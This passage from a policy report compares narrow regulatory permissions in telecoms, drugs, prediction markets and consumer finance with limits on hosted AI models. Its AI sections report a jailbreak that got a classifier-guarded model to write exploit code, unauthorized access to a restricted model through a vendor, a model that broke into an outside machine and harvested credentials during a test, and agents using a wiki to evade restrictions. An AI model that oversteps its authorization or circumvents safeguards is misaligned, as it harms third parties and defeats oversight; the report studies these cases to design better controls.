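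FRONTIER and the SAFE AI Act could produce narrow permissions through bargaining. A company that expects the government to block a public release has good reason to offer a more limited one, much as OpenAI accepted a limited preview of GPT-5.6. Under a statute, the company could at least compare the government's demands with published terms and threaten to sue. The accord's auditors could not grant permission, although a bad audit might lead officials to ask for a narrow permission.

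The SAFE AI Act's timetable makes such bargaining especially likely at first. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the bill's other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Until then, the government would have clear legal power to stop a model but would lack most of the system meant to guide how that power is used.

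## Do permission holders keep to the terms?

A cap on users contains risk only if the permission holder keeps to it. If extra people get in, or approved people use the product for something else, the regulator loses control of exposure to the risk and draws the wrong lessons from what it sees. When CFTC staff withdrew PredictIt's no-action letter in 2022, they said PredictIt had broken the letter's terms.

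Compliance seems to depend heavily on when a condition must be met. A company that has to solve a problem before it starts earns nothing until it does, so it has more reason to finish than a company that can sell its product after only promising to finish a study later.

### LightSquared's condition before launch

In 2010 the American satellite company LightSquared was planning a nationwide mobile broadband network. It held a license for satellite frequencies, and rules from 2003 let it add ground transmitters to supplement its satellite service. According to the FCC's *Order and Authorization* (2011), the company said it had spent $600 million on a new satellite, and it was paying another operator $337.5 million over 15 months so that both could rearrange their frequencies. It had also committed to cover at least 100 million Americans with its ground network by the end of 2012.

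On January 26, 2011, the FCC waived a rule about the phones that LightSquared's customers could sell. A few weeks earlier, the GPS industry had warned that the company's ground transmitters would overwhelm GPS receivers, which are built to pick up very faint signals from space. The FCC therefore barred LightSquared from starting commercial service under the waiver until the FCC had consulted the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which represents federal agencies on radio matters, concluded that the problem was solved, and sent LightSquared a letter saying so. LightSquared could not start service if the FCC did not reply, whereas a drug trial can begin if the FDA does not respond within 30 days.

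The first tests found widespread interference with GPS. LightSquared offered to use only the lower 10 MHz of its frequencies for the first few years, and in September 2011 the FCC asked for more tests of that plan. The agency repeated in *Status of Testing in Connection with LightSquared’s Request* (2011) that service could not begin until it was satisfied that the GPS concerns were resolved. Federal agencies ran the new tests in October and November. In December Congress barred the FCC from spending money to lift the condition before it had resolved those concerns.

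On February 14, 2012, NTIA reported that the reduced plan would still disrupt both ordinary GPS receivers and the certified ones that aircraft use. It found no remedy that would leave LightSquared with an adequate commercial network. The FCC announced that it would not lift the prohibition, according to the US government's *Interference Studies Lead FCC to Block LightSquared Operations* (2012). The agencies had tested only existing receivers because the upgrades companies had proposed were not yet available.

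The condition also exposed a mistake in the FCC's earlier permissions. LightSquared would have caused the interference while staying inside its own frequencies, so the ordinary limits in its license would not have prevented it. The FCC had also removed a cap on the number of ground transmitters in 2005. The GPS industry had raised a different interference problem in 2009 and declared it resolved a month later. According to the FCC's *Comment Sought on Letter from NTIA Regarding LightSquared Network* (2012), the new results appeared to apply to the whole ground service that the agency had authorized in 2004 and 2010. The FCC proposed to cancel the waiver and suspend the older authorization indefinitely.

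This is good evidence that a condition can hold even when a company has committed nearly a billion dollars. But this condition was easy to enforce, because nobody can secretly run a nationwide network of powerful transmitters, and engineers could measure the harm in a test chamber before any customers signed up. The refusal was also expensive for the company and did not end the dispute. Neenan (2026), in *Aviation Groups, Iridium Still Don’t Like Ligado-AST Space Mobile Deal*, reports that Ligado, as LightSquared is now called, is seeking evidence for a $39 billion lawsuit against the Defense Department.

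### Drug companies' promises to finish trials

Under its accelerated approval program, the FDA can approve a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumor size that is reasonably likely to predict whether patients will benefit. The program relies on the company's promise to run a confirmatory trial, usually while the drug is on sale, to find out whether patients do benefit.

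The inspector general of the US health department examined the program's record in a 2022 report, HHS OIG's *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*. The FDA had granted 278 accelerated approvals from 1992 to the end of 2021. With a figure for completed trials from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, the approvals divide as follows:

| Status by May 2022 | Approvals | Share of all 278 |
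|---|---|---|
| Confirmatory trials completed | 139 | 50% |
| Trials incomplete, none past its original date | 69 | 25% |
| Trials incomplete, at least one past its original date | 35 | 13% |
| Approval withdrawn | 35 | 13% |

Most companies were therefore not openly in breach of their terms. The table understates delay, though, because some of the completed trials may have finished late, and 70 of the approvals dated from 2020 and 2021, so many of their deadlines had not yet arrived. Completed trials took an average of four years. Trials for four of the late approvals were between five and nearly twelve years overdue.

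A company loses little from a late trial while its drug keeps selling. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programs, spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on the 18 drugs with overdue trials. Delay can also cause further delay, because patients who can already get a drug have less reason to join a trial in which they might receive something else.

These figures don't include a count of trials that failed to show a benefit, and withdrawals are a rough guide to that number at best, since a company may also withdraw a drug that sells badly. MedPath describes three cases that ended differently. The FDA withdrew Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2023 because the evidence showed no improvement in newborns' health. Biogen withdrew its Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm in 2024 after disappointing sales. Exondys, a treatment for a muscle-wasting disease, was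 still on the market eight years after approval, although its trial had not yet provided evidence that it worked.

The HHS inspector general reported on the program again in January 2025 and found problems with the FDA's use of it for 3 of 24 drugs. The agency had approved all three despite concerns from its own reviewers, its outside advisers or both. In the report, as quoted by Pharmacy Times (2025), the inspector general called the confirmatory trial the FDA's "primary guardrail" and added that the agency has difficulty withdrawing a drug that fails one. A company that expects the FDA to have this difficulty has less reason to fear a failed trial.

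Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome studied the timing of confirmatory trials for drugs approved from 2012 to 2021 and concluded that manufacturers "face few consequences for delays", HCPLive reports. Congress had already changed the law in 2022. The reform gave the FDA more power to make sure a trial is under way before it approves a drug, and it requires companies to report their progress every six months, according to RAPS. The new power turns part of what companies used to promise into a condition they must meet before selling the drug.

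### The safety program for fast-acting fentanyl

Fentanyl is a powerful opioid painkiller. Its fast-acting forms, which include lozenges and sprays, are for cancer patients who already take opioids around the clock but still have sudden bouts of severe pain. Even one dose can fatally slow breathing in someone whose body isn't used to opioids, so in December 2011 the FDA approved a restricted program for these drugs. Doctors, pharmacists and patients had to enroll and certify that they understood who could safely take the drugs, and the manufacturers had to assess the program regularly.

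Rollman, Heyward and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy*, obtained 4,877 pages of FDA documents about the program's first five years. A year in, only about 12% of surveyed doctors wrongly thought they could prescribe the drugs to patients without opioid tolerance. The FDA and the manufacturers had agreed that a 65% rate of correct answers would show adequate understanding, so the doctors easily met the standard on this question. The FDA and the manufacturers had set no numerical target for reducing harm to patients.

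Insurance records in the fourth annual assessment, however, showed that 12,916 of the 25,322 patients who received the drugs, or 51%, had no sign of opioid tolerance in their prescription history. A year later the share ranged from 34.6% to 55.4%, depending on the product. Meanwhile, the manufacturers' own system for catching violations had recorded no prescriptions to such patients, and the manufacturers had removed no doctors for inappropriate prescribing.

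Insurance records can miss drugs that a patient paid for in cash, and the FDA later asked the manufacturers to validate their way of judging tolerance. But even if half of the 12,916 patients were misclassified, more than 6,000 people would still have received a drug that could stop their breathing. In the two-year survey, 39% of doctors also admitted to breaking a different limit by prescribing the drugs for long-term pain that wasn't caused by cancer. Doctors may legally prescribe a drug for an unapproved use, but this use went against the program's training.

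The FDA was slow to act. After the first assessment it softened one of the forms, because doctors and manufacturers had complained that the wording limited clinical judgment. Doctors now had to state only that they understood the term "opioid-tolerant", not that their patient was opioid-tolerant. The agency did not ask for insurance data until August 2015, more than three years after the program began, and it generally took eight to ten months to reply to the manufacturers' reports. In December 2017 it concluded that the program was failing to meet its overall goal, and asked for more analysis.

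Prescribing followed the same pattern. *Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program* (Fleischman, Auth and colleagues, 2019), a separate study, looked at how many prescriptions doctors wrote. The number fell in the program's first year and then rose to nearly its earlier level, according to Psychiatric News' *REMS Program for Fentanyl Formulation Found to Be Inadequate* (2019).

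The FDA strengthened the program in December 2020. The changes, described in FDA's *Questions and Answers*, require a doctor to document the patient's tolerance with every outpatient prescription and the pharmacy to verify it before dispensing the drug. They took effect in March 2021, nine years after the program began. By September 2024, fewer than 150 patients were still taking the drugs, and the manufacturers had decided to stop making them. The tighter rules may have contributed to that decline, but doctors were also becoming more cautious about opioids in general, so it is hard to say how much.

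The manufacturers had met many of their own obligations, such as running the enrollment system, paying for surveys and sending in reports. The limit failed when individual doctors decided whether patients qualified, and for nine years nobody had to check those decisions before patients got the drug. Permissions for AI have a similar structure, because the developer holds the permission while its customers, and sometimes the model, do the things the permission is meant to limit.

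### Which limits on an AI model can anyone check?

The operator of a hosted model has better records than a drug manufacturer, since every request passes through its computers. How much those records help depends on the limit:

| Limit | What the operator can check | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Named users | Which account sent a request | Someone shares a login or gets in through a contractor |
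| Place | An organization's address and where a connection seems to come from | A user gives a false address or connects through another country |
| Volume | The exact number of requests and the amount of text | One user opens several accounts |
| Blocked subjects | Whether a classifier flags a request | A user disguises a dangerous request as an ordinary one |
| Autonomy | What the model does with the tools it has | The model reaches a system that nobody expected it to reach |

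Volume limits are the easiest terms to enforce, because companies already measure use for billing. When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic let subscribers on most paid plans use up to half of their weekly allowance on it for the first week, a limit its systems could apply automatically. The government's 2026 permissions, however, included no volume limit.

Limits on place work better for organizations than for individuals. After the June 12 letter, Anthropic couldn't check individual users' nationality, but it could distinguish between organizations using the older Mythos Preview. Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that the security companies Dragos and Cisco kept their preview access while the EU's cybersecurity agency was cut off. With ordinary accounts, a determined foreign user can lie, as the Chinese laboratories with fraudulent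 Claude accounts did.

### Unauthorized access to Mythos

Limiting a model to approved organizations works only if the people and suppliers who can reach it are secure. Members of a private chat group on Discord, a messaging service, reportedly got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. They used the access of one member, who worked for an Anthropic contractor, and guessed the model's online address using information that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training company.

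*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) takes these details from Bloomberg, which also reported that the group had used the model continuously and still had access about two weeks later. The group had not used Mythos for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems. According to SC Media's *Anthropic probes alleged third-party breach of Claude Mythos*, Anthropic later said that its own systems were unaffected and the breach had stayed within the vendor's environment.

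That concerns Anthropic's network, but what matters for a permission is whether the limit on who could use the model worked. It did not, because unapproved people used the model. They got in through a supplier to Anthropic, so vetting the Glasswing partners more closely would not have stopped them.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people probably had access through the approved companies. For example, if 5,000 people have access and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak is over 99%. A cap of 50 organizations doesn't limit how many people within them have access. Lindner also said that if a random online group had got in, China must have too, but he had no direct evidence for that, and access through one careless contractor doesn't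 prove it.

### How well Fable 5's safeguards hold

Fable 5 relied on limits on subject matter because anyone could open an account. The bypass that led to the June shutdown got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocks this technique in over 99% of cases.

The figure covers a single technique, so it does not measure what share of all dangerous requests the classifier catches. An attacker can also try again. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 63% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and Anthropic says the few answers that get past the classifier are not detailed enough to help an attacker. But because attackers can retry, a limit on subjects works better if the operator also notices repeated attempts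 and closes the account.

Anthropic argued that even the original bypass did little harm. In its tests, several weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The company stood to benefit from this result, though anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison.

Anthropic's explanation is that it set the classifier to block many requests that were probably harmless. This created what it calls a safety margin, so that someone who got slightly past the classifier would still be far from anything dangerous. It classed the bypasses reported by June 30 as minor intrusions into that margin. The most serious type would be a universal bypass, which unlocks a range of harmful abilities. Anthropic said nobody had found one for Fable 5, but that making a model completely resistant to bypasses is probably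 impossible.

A wide margin makes compliance harder to define. Any bypass is a breach if the permission requires the classifier to block certain requests, but a bypass that yields only routine security work isn't a breach if the permission requires the developer to keep dangerous abilities from the public. Neither the June 12 letter nor the three commitments that replaced it settled which standard applied. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have begun drafting a scale that would rate a bypass by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how much work an attacker needs to do and how easy it is to find.

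Anthropic reported that government researchers at CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* repeats this assessment but also attributes it to Anthropic. Anthropic's summary included no figures from CAISI, so outsiders can't tell how many attacks the researchers tried or how many worked. It also didn't say how many more false alarms the new classifier raises during ordinary coding, so it's hard to judge how much the improvement hindered legitimate users.

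The new classifier resembles LightSquared's condition in one respect, since Anthropic built it and CAISI tested it before the public got Fable 5 back. Anthropic's commitments to look for risks and report malicious use are more like a drug company's promise of a later trial. These commitments have no deadline, and the government learns about most failures from Anthropic.

### When the model exceeds its authorization

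An AI model that acts on its own can move into settings its permission doesn't cover, even when the developer and the user both intend to follow the rules, whereas a drug cannot move itself from the intended patient to someone else.

In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. It found six in which models had broken into the working systems of outside organizations, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Mythos 5, the subject of the June 26 exemption, was one of the models involved. In September the company disclosed another incident that its first search had missed. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* that Anthropic then extended the search to 481 million transcripts and found no further cases.

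The missed incident happened in January, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a hacking exercise. The model accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to quit, but a fault in the test setup kept the session running. It tried to quit seven more times. Eventually it got onto the internet and into an outside party's machine, which it said it believed was part of the exercise. It used a password it found there to gain full control, collected more credentials, changed the machine's settings and read one person's private information.

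The limits on where it could go and what it could attack both failed, and it stopped only when it had used up its allowance of text.

Seven known cases in about 141,000 runs is roughly 1 in 20,000. These were hacking tests, so the rate for ordinary use is probably much lower. But an approved organization may run a model far more than 20,000 times, and many of the partners with access to Mythos use it for this type of work. A permission that only specifies who may use the model does not reduce this risk.

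Outsiders sometimes notice such behavior before the developer reports it. In early September, a group called the Nightingale Collective published evidence that AI agents had left about 18,000 posts on a little-known German wiki during a web research task. The agents, which identified themselves as OpenAI's, had used the site to share answers and get around restrictions. OpenAI confirmed the incident and said the industry has no clear standard for reporting such misbehavior.

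### Data that would settle the question

The evidence so far comes from a handful of cases, and researchers tend to study programs that have gone wrong. The 2022 drug reform offers a fairer test of whether conditions work better when they apply before launch. If companies whose trials were under way at approval finish on time much more often than earlier companies did, the timing of the condition probably made the difference. Researchers will need several more years of results and will have to account for disease type and trial size.

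The fentanyl program's most useful lesson for AI is to measure compliance using records that the permission holder doesn't produce for that purpose. Surveys and violation reports were reassuring for years, but insurance claims later gave a less reassuring picture. The nearest equivalent for a hosted model would be a random sample of its traffic, which independent auditors could check against the terms. By the rule of three used for drug trials, auditors would need 60,000 sampled sessions with no violations to rule out a violation rate of 1 in 20,000.

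Auditors could also measure how many violations the developer misses. They might plant 20 violations, such as logins by unapproved people or disguised requests on a blocked subject, and count how many the developer catches. If it catches 15, its detection rate is 75%, so a report of 12 real violations would suggest that about 16 had occurred. Anthropic's first search found three of the four incidents now known, which hints at how many violations a developer might miss. That search's true detection rate could be lower, since nobody knows how many incidents both searches missed.

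Independent evaluators still have uneven access to models. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK's AI Security Institute. A day later Anthropic said it had signed an agreement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In a May letter to President Trump, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) cited the unauthorized use of Mythos as a reason to require reports of serious incidents even when a model has not been publicly released. The group also wanted near misses reported, so that officials could learn from failures that had not yet caused harm.

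Such reports would need to include how many individuals had access, how long each breach lasted before anyone noticed, and what happened to the account or supplier responsible. In the Mythos case, the public knows that outsiders had access for about two weeks, but not how many requests they made or whether Anthropic would have found them without Bloomberg's report.

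## Can a permission be withdrawn or widened in time?

A regulator that grants a narrow permission has to end it quickly if the activity proves dangerous, and should loosen the limits if it proves safe. CFTC staff kept the power to do either with PredictIt. But they took nearly eight years to act on violations that they said had begun in 2014, and the market's operators, who first asked for a change to the trader limit in 2017, waited about as long for it.

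### How PredictIt outgrew its letter

Of the first 33 contracts on PredictIt, 14 were not about elections, according to *Victoria University of Wellington response to CFTC Letter No. 23-03* (Nightingale and Barker, 2023). In November 2014, less than a month after the CFTC issued PredictIt's no-action letter, a division lawyer objected by email to a contract on the number of Ebola cases in the United States, writing that it seemed to have no relationship to elections or "any other meaningful political question". PredictIt stopped trading in that contract at once and kept the others, since he had not objected to them.

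Nightingale and Barker, who were the University's lawyers, say this email was the only written guidance the University received on what the letter covered. By the lawyers' account, staff later narrowed their reading of the letter in conversation. In 2020 staff wanted contracts to be closely related to a particular election, and in June 2022 they suggested that only US elections might count.

Meanwhile the market grew from about 15,000 funded accounts in 2015 to 43,000 in 2019. Aristotle, the company hired to check identities, took over most of the daily work, including the trading software and the wording of contracts. In 2017 its lawyers asked for relief from the limit of 5,000 traders per contract. People who had bought a contract or two and then stopped trading still counted toward the limit, so newcomers couldn't get in and existing traders struggled to find anyone to trade with. Staff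 replied that the request had to come from the University. The University made the request that December and again in 2019, and staff asked many questions but left the limit in place.

### The withdrawal

On August 4, 2022, the division withdrew the letter. The only reason it gave publicly, which the CFTC (2022) announcement repeated, was that the University had not followed the letter's terms. PredictIt had until February 15, 2023 to close its remaining contracts.

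Staff had given the University three reasons in a private meeting that June: Aristotle was running the market instead of the professors, a University subsidiary was receiving money from Aristotle, and many contracts were outside the permitted subjects. Staff put these reasons in writing only in March 2023, after PredictIt's supporters had sued. In that letter (CFTC, 2023), they also objected to the fees, which were 10% of a trader's profits and 5% of withdrawals.

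The complaint about Aristotle was the strongest. The University had told the regulator's staff about the company's growing role several times, but that was not the same as getting the regulator's agreement. The complaints about money were weaker. The subsidiary received $2,000 a month toward its overhead, and Nightingale and Barker say the market had lost money over its lifetime.

Staff objected to the subject matter of 17 contracts, including one on whether an accused lion poacher would be extradited to Zimbabwe. The University's lawyers pointed out that PredictIt had offered 6,829 markets, so the disputed ones made up about 0.25%. But staff had presented the 17 as examples, and if the letter covered only elections, the true share was much higher, because 14 of the first 33 contracts would have fallen outside it. The two sides still disagreed about what the letter allowed after years of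 phone calls.

Staff also complained that PredictIt had taken far more of their time than they had planned for a market that was supposed to be unregulated.

### *Clarke v. CFTC*

Traders, academics and the market's operators sued in September 2022, but the University did not join them. In January 2023 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ordered the CFTC to let existing contracts keep trading during the appeal. In July it ruled by two votes to one that the withdrawal was probably unlawful.

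In *Clarke v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (2023), the Fifth Circuit majority first had to decide whether a court could review the withdrawal. The CFTC argued that the letter gave nobody a right to do anything. But the majority counted it as a license under the Administrative Procedure Act's broad definition, because the University had wanted permission before spending heavily on a market. Staff had also written that the relief would "allow" the University to operate.

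A court can usually review only a final decision. The majority considered the withdrawal final because nobody inside the CFTC could hear an appeal, and because CFTC regulations say a recipient "may rely" on a no-action letter. The CFTC also compared the withdrawal to a prosecutor's decision whether to bring a case, which courts rarely review. The majority answered that the precedents involved outsiders trying to force an agency to act against somebody else's letter, whereas the people suing here had relied on the letter themselves.

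The rest of the case was easy because staff had given no explanation and had not considered milder steps, such as letting existing contracts run to their end. The judges gave the March 2023 letter no weight because it came after oral argument and violated their January order. They added that the law gives a license holder a chance to correct violations, and that staff had still not offered one.

Judge James Ho agreed with the result but acknowledged that it conflicted with decisions from other appeals courts, including the Second, Third and Seventh Circuits. He also stressed that the ruling was preliminary. Judge James Graves dissented, arguing that a staff promise not to recommend enforcement isn't formal consent. His reading fits the regulation's text better, because the same passage that lets recipients rely on a letter also makes it binding only on the division that issued it, though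 the majority better describes how companies use these letters.

### Easy to grant and hard to undo

Connor Raso, writing for Brookings, objected that the ruling turns no-action letters into a "one-way ratchet". Staff can issue a letter quickly without public comment, but he thought the whole agency would have to follow formal procedures to cancel it. Officials who want less regulation could then use letters to bind their successors, while officials who want more would still have to write rules. He predicted that some agencies would stop issuing letters and others would add disclaimers or leave out their reasoning to keep courts from treating the letters as licenses.

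Raso probably overstates how hard withdrawal has become. The court faulted the CFTC for giving no reasons and no chance to comply, but it did not require a vote of the full Commission. CFTC staff would have had a much stronger case if they had sent their three complaints in writing in June 2022, given the University a few months to take back control, and let existing contracts run out.

Recipients reply that without such protection a letter is worth little. Todd, Morrissey and Valle (2023), in *5th Circ. Ruling Will Spur Challenges To No-Action Letters*, say it is hard to see the benefit of a letter that an agency can revoke without explanation. In PredictIt's case, traders would have had to sell at prices distorted by the shutdown, and academics would have lost usable data. Todd and colleagues also suggest that agencies could let companies appeal a withdrawal internally. An agency could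 then argue that the staff's decision wasn't final, which would probably keep the dispute out of court until the appeal was over.

The outcome for PredictIt was close to what Raso feared. The CFTC, under new leadership, resolved the case in July 2025. According to PredictIt (2025), the final judgment declared the attempts to close the market invalid and barred the CFTC from using the market's current structure as grounds to try again. Staff had reserved the right to cancel the letter at their discretion, but a court order now protects it.

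In the same month the CFTC removed the trader limit, for essentially the reason Aristotle's lawyers had given in 2017. It also raised the limit per person from $850 to $3,500, while inflation alone would have raised it to only about $1,150. An American nonprofit was to take over operation, and it may pay its board and hire Aristotle to run the market. The new terms therefore allow much of what staff had called a violation.

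With no trader limit, there is also no limit on the total invested in a contract. If 20,000 people each put in $3,500, the total is $70 million, while the old terms capped it at $4.25 million. Staff wrote that the limit per person would keep the market small. The caps had been justified by the danger that trading would tempt people to interfere with an election, but staff cited no evidence on whether it had done so in more than ten years.

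The CFTC gave full approval that September, licensing Aristotle to run a regulated exchange and clearinghouse. The applications had been pending since late 2021, according to Bloomberg Law's *PredictIt Gains CFTC Approval to Launch Regulated Exchange* (2025). Six months after the approval, Aristotle sold the exchange and clearinghouse to Underdog, a fantasy-sports company, but kept PredictIt, according to *Underdog Buys Aristotle DCM, DCO Spots* (James, 2026). The timing suggests that a change of leadership at the CFTC did more to widen the permission than anything researchers had learned from the market.

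Raso's prediction that agencies would stop using letters has not come true at the CFTC. In December 2025 its staff excused four prediction-market companies from some reporting rules, and again reserved the right to end the relief at their discretion, according to Finance Magnates' *CFTC Spares Polymarket, Gemini, Aristotle and MIAXdx From Swap Reporting Rules*. But an agency that favors the industry has little reason to fear being bound by its own letters, so this example is weak evidence of what a stricter agency would do.

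His worry about binding successors looks better founded. Shaw (2026), in *The CFTC Is Tying Its Own Hands on Prediction Markets*, describes a rule the CFTC proposed in June 2026. The rule would treat the agency's failure to review a new contract as approval, which a later commission might find hard to reverse.

### A program that changed with its directors

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates lending and other consumer finance, has changed its policy on no-action letters so often that companies could hardly plan around it.

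Under the narrow 2016 version, staff could change a letter whenever they liked, and the letter did not bind the director. In 2019, during President Trump's first term, the CFPB told recipients that they could reasonably rely on its commitments and that it expected terminations to be "quite rare". In 2022, under Rohit Chopra, a director appointed by President Biden, the CFPB dropped the program as ineffective. Banking Dive reports that some companies had publicly claimed benefits the CFPB had expressly not given them. ICBA (2022), a community-bank trade group that had supported the policies, reports that the CFPB also said they fell short on transparency and public participation.

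Chopra's CFPB then revived the program on January 10, 2025, ten days before Trump returned to office. The new policy was meant to fix several faults in the old one, including the lack of an expiry date and the risk that a single firm would dominate, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell (2025). Four months later, in May, the acting director, Russell Vought, withdrew it along with dozens of other guidance documents, although he wrote that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final" (PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*). According to the withdrawal notice, CFPB (2025), the agency wanted to keep only guidance that was necessary and reduced the burden of compliance, which is an odd reason to drop a program meant to relieve companies of legal risk.

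Party politics explains only some of these changes, since Chopra both ended and revived the program, and Trump's appointees both widened and withdrew it. The changes were easy to make because the program rested on policy statements, which a director can rescind immediately. A company developing a loan product over several years could have applied under one policy and launched under another.

### Compounded weight-loss drugs

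An exemption tied to its original reason is supposed to avoid such swings, because it ends when the reason does. US drug law has an exemption of this kind for shortages. Compounding pharmacies, which prepare drugs for particular patients, normally may not make large amounts of what is essentially a copy of an approved drug, but the restriction loosens while the FDA lists that drug as in short supply. The FDA does not review compounded drugs for safety, effectiveness or quality before patients get them.

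Demand for two weight-loss drugs, semaglutide (sold as Wegovy) and tirzepatide (sold as Zepbound), exceeded supply in 2022, and both went on the shortage list. Pharmacies and online health companies began selling cheaper copies. The exemption did not cap the number of patients. In August 2025 Novo Nordisk, which makes Wegovy, estimated that about a million Americans were using compounded versions of such drugs, though the company had an interest in making the problem look large.

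The FDA declared the tirzepatide shortage over in October 2024. After compounders sued, the agency reconsidered and in December issued a fuller decision with the same result. In February 2025 it declared the semaglutide shortage over too, and gave pharmacies 60 days and larger compounding facilities 90 days to stop compounding it. A federal judge in Texas, whose decisions are appealed to the court that decided *Clarke*, refused to let the compounders continue while they challenged the FDA's findings. Unlike CFTC staff in 2022, the FDA had a condition known in advance, a written explanation and a period for winding down.

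Sales continued anyway, and many sellers changed the dose or added a vitamin and called the result personalized, because pharmacies may still compound a drug for a patient who needs something different from the approved product. Novo Nordisk made its estimate of a million users months after the last deadline. In February 2026 the online health company Hims & Hers announced a compounded semaglutide pill for $49. The FDA said the next day that it would restrict the ingredients of unapproved versions, and the company dropped the pill within days.

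So the exemption ended on time in law but took much longer to end in practice. By then a large industry depended on it, and many patients could not afford the approved drugs. A cap on the number of patients would have made the exemption easier to end but left more people untreated during the shortage.

### Does *Clarke* protect an AI company?

Anthropic's exemption of June 26, 2026 was easier to withdraw than PredictIt's letter. The Commerce Department issued it under the export-control statute, which contains a provision, 50 U.S.C. 4821, that exempts the department's work under that law from sections 551, 553 to 559 and 701 to 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act. *Clarke* depended on those sections at almost every step:

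- Section 551 defines a license.
- Section 558 gives a license holder the chance to correct violations.
- Sections 702 and 704 let injured people challenge a final decision.
- Section 706 lets a court set aside an arbitrary one.

A company that lost an export exemption without explanation therefore couldn't win by citing *Clarke*, even in the Fifth Circuit.

It could still make constitutional claims, as PredictIt's supporters had begun to do before their case ended. Their *Plaintiffs' Motion for Leave to File Third Amended Complaint* (2025) claimed that the CFTC had denied them adequate notice and a hearing. It also argued that closing the market would keep information from the press, and a news outlet, the Washington Free Beacon, asked to join the plaintiffs. But a claim about notice and a hearing usually requires an entitlement to what the government took away, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick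 had reserved the right to change the list of approved organizations at any time. OpenAI would have had even less to challenge if officials had prolonged its limited preview, because there was no formal order.

*Clarke* would matter more if Congress passed a law requiring approval for new models, because the Administrative Procedure Act would apply unless that law said otherwise. An agency could still suspend a dangerous model at once, because Section 558 waives the advance notice and the chance to comply when public health, interest or safety requires it. Using that exception against a small betting market would have been hard to justify.

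### Expiry, automatic widening and reasoned withdrawal

A permission with an expiry date ends unless officials renew it. If PredictIt's letter had needed renewal every two years, staff would have had to decide in 2016, 2018 and 2020 whether Aristotle could run the market and whether the trader limit still made sense.

The right length for a permission depends on how fast the activity changes. If a permission can end only at expiry, and a problem appears at a random time, the permission will continue for an average of half its term after that, or six months for a one-year permission. A one-year term could also outlast the model it covers, as it would have with Fable 5. Officials would still need a way to act sooner in an emergency.

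Under section 558, if a holder applies for renewal on time, a license for a continuing activity doesn't expire until the agency decides. If no-action letters are licenses, a slow agency could extend one by accident. The rule doesn't cover export permissions, and an expiry date may be most useful there because courts offer so little protection. The prohibition could also have an expiry date. The June 12 restrictions on Anthropic ran "until further notice", but with a 30-day limit the department would have had to justify renewing them.

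Renewal records would show whether expiry dates are useful. They are if officials change or refuse some permissions at renewal, and the refused ones tend to have the most violations. If officials renew every permission unchanged, the dates only add paperwork.

A permission can state in advance what evidence will automatically raise its limits, which would spare holders an eight-year wait like PredictIt's. PredictIt's new limit per person is partly automatic because it equals the limit on individual campaign contributions, which rises with inflation every two years. But that increase doesn't depend on whether the market is safe.

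A permission for an AI model might let the developer go from 20 approved organizations to 100 once independent testers had tried for a set number of hours to defeat the model's safeguards and failed. A month without incidents would be a poor trigger, since vetted users would rarely cause any. The limit also shouldn't rise just because officials missed a deadline, which is the weakness of the CFTC's 2026 proposal.

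A regulator could test a trigger by comparing the rate of violations per organization before and after each step. If the rate doubled as the group grew from 20 to 100 organizations, total violations would rise tenfold, and the trigger would be too loose.

In a reasoned withdrawal, the agency names the broken term in writing, sets a deadline for fixing it, and explains its decision if it ends the permission. It can also withdraw only part of the permission. CFTC staff could have ordered PredictIt to drop the disputed contracts, and officials overseeing a hosted AI model could cut off one organization or lower the number of requests allowed. None of this works once an open-weight model has been released.

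The best measure of whether a permission can be withdrawn in time is how long the activity continues after the agency objects. PredictIt stopped its Ebola contract immediately after a single email in which staff objected to that contract specifically. But when staff tried to close the whole market with one unexplained sentence, they spent almost three years in court and the market stayed open.

Researchers could also test whether giving recipients more protection makes agencies less willing to issue letters. They could count the letters each agency issued before and after July 2023, and compare agencies whose rules let recipients rely on a letter with those whose rules don't. If the first group cut back much more, and changes of leadership didn't explain it, Raso would be right that *Clarke* hurts the companies it was meant to protect.

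## Does restricted activity move offshore?

A regulator that can enforce a permission and withdraw it in time still controls only the holder, so the effect on total risk also depends on how much of the restricted activity continues elsewhere. Economists have measured this leakage rate at about a third for UK banks. The evidence from other industries is less direct. A cap on currency trading seems mostly to have held, but Americans still traded billions of dollars a year on a betting site despite a ban on it.

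### Foreign bank branches in the UK

Between 1998 and 2007, the UK's Financial Services Authority set a separate capital requirement for each bank it supervised, ranging from 8% to 23% of the bank's risk-weighted assets. Owners' money usually costs a bank more than borrowing, so it tends to lend less when its requirement rises.

Foreign banks could operate in the UK through a subsidiary or a branch. A subsidiary is a separate British company, so the Authority set its requirement. A branch is part of its foreign parent and followed the rules of the parent's home country, which typically required only 8%. A British company that couldn't get a loan from a regulated bank could try a foreign branch in the same city.

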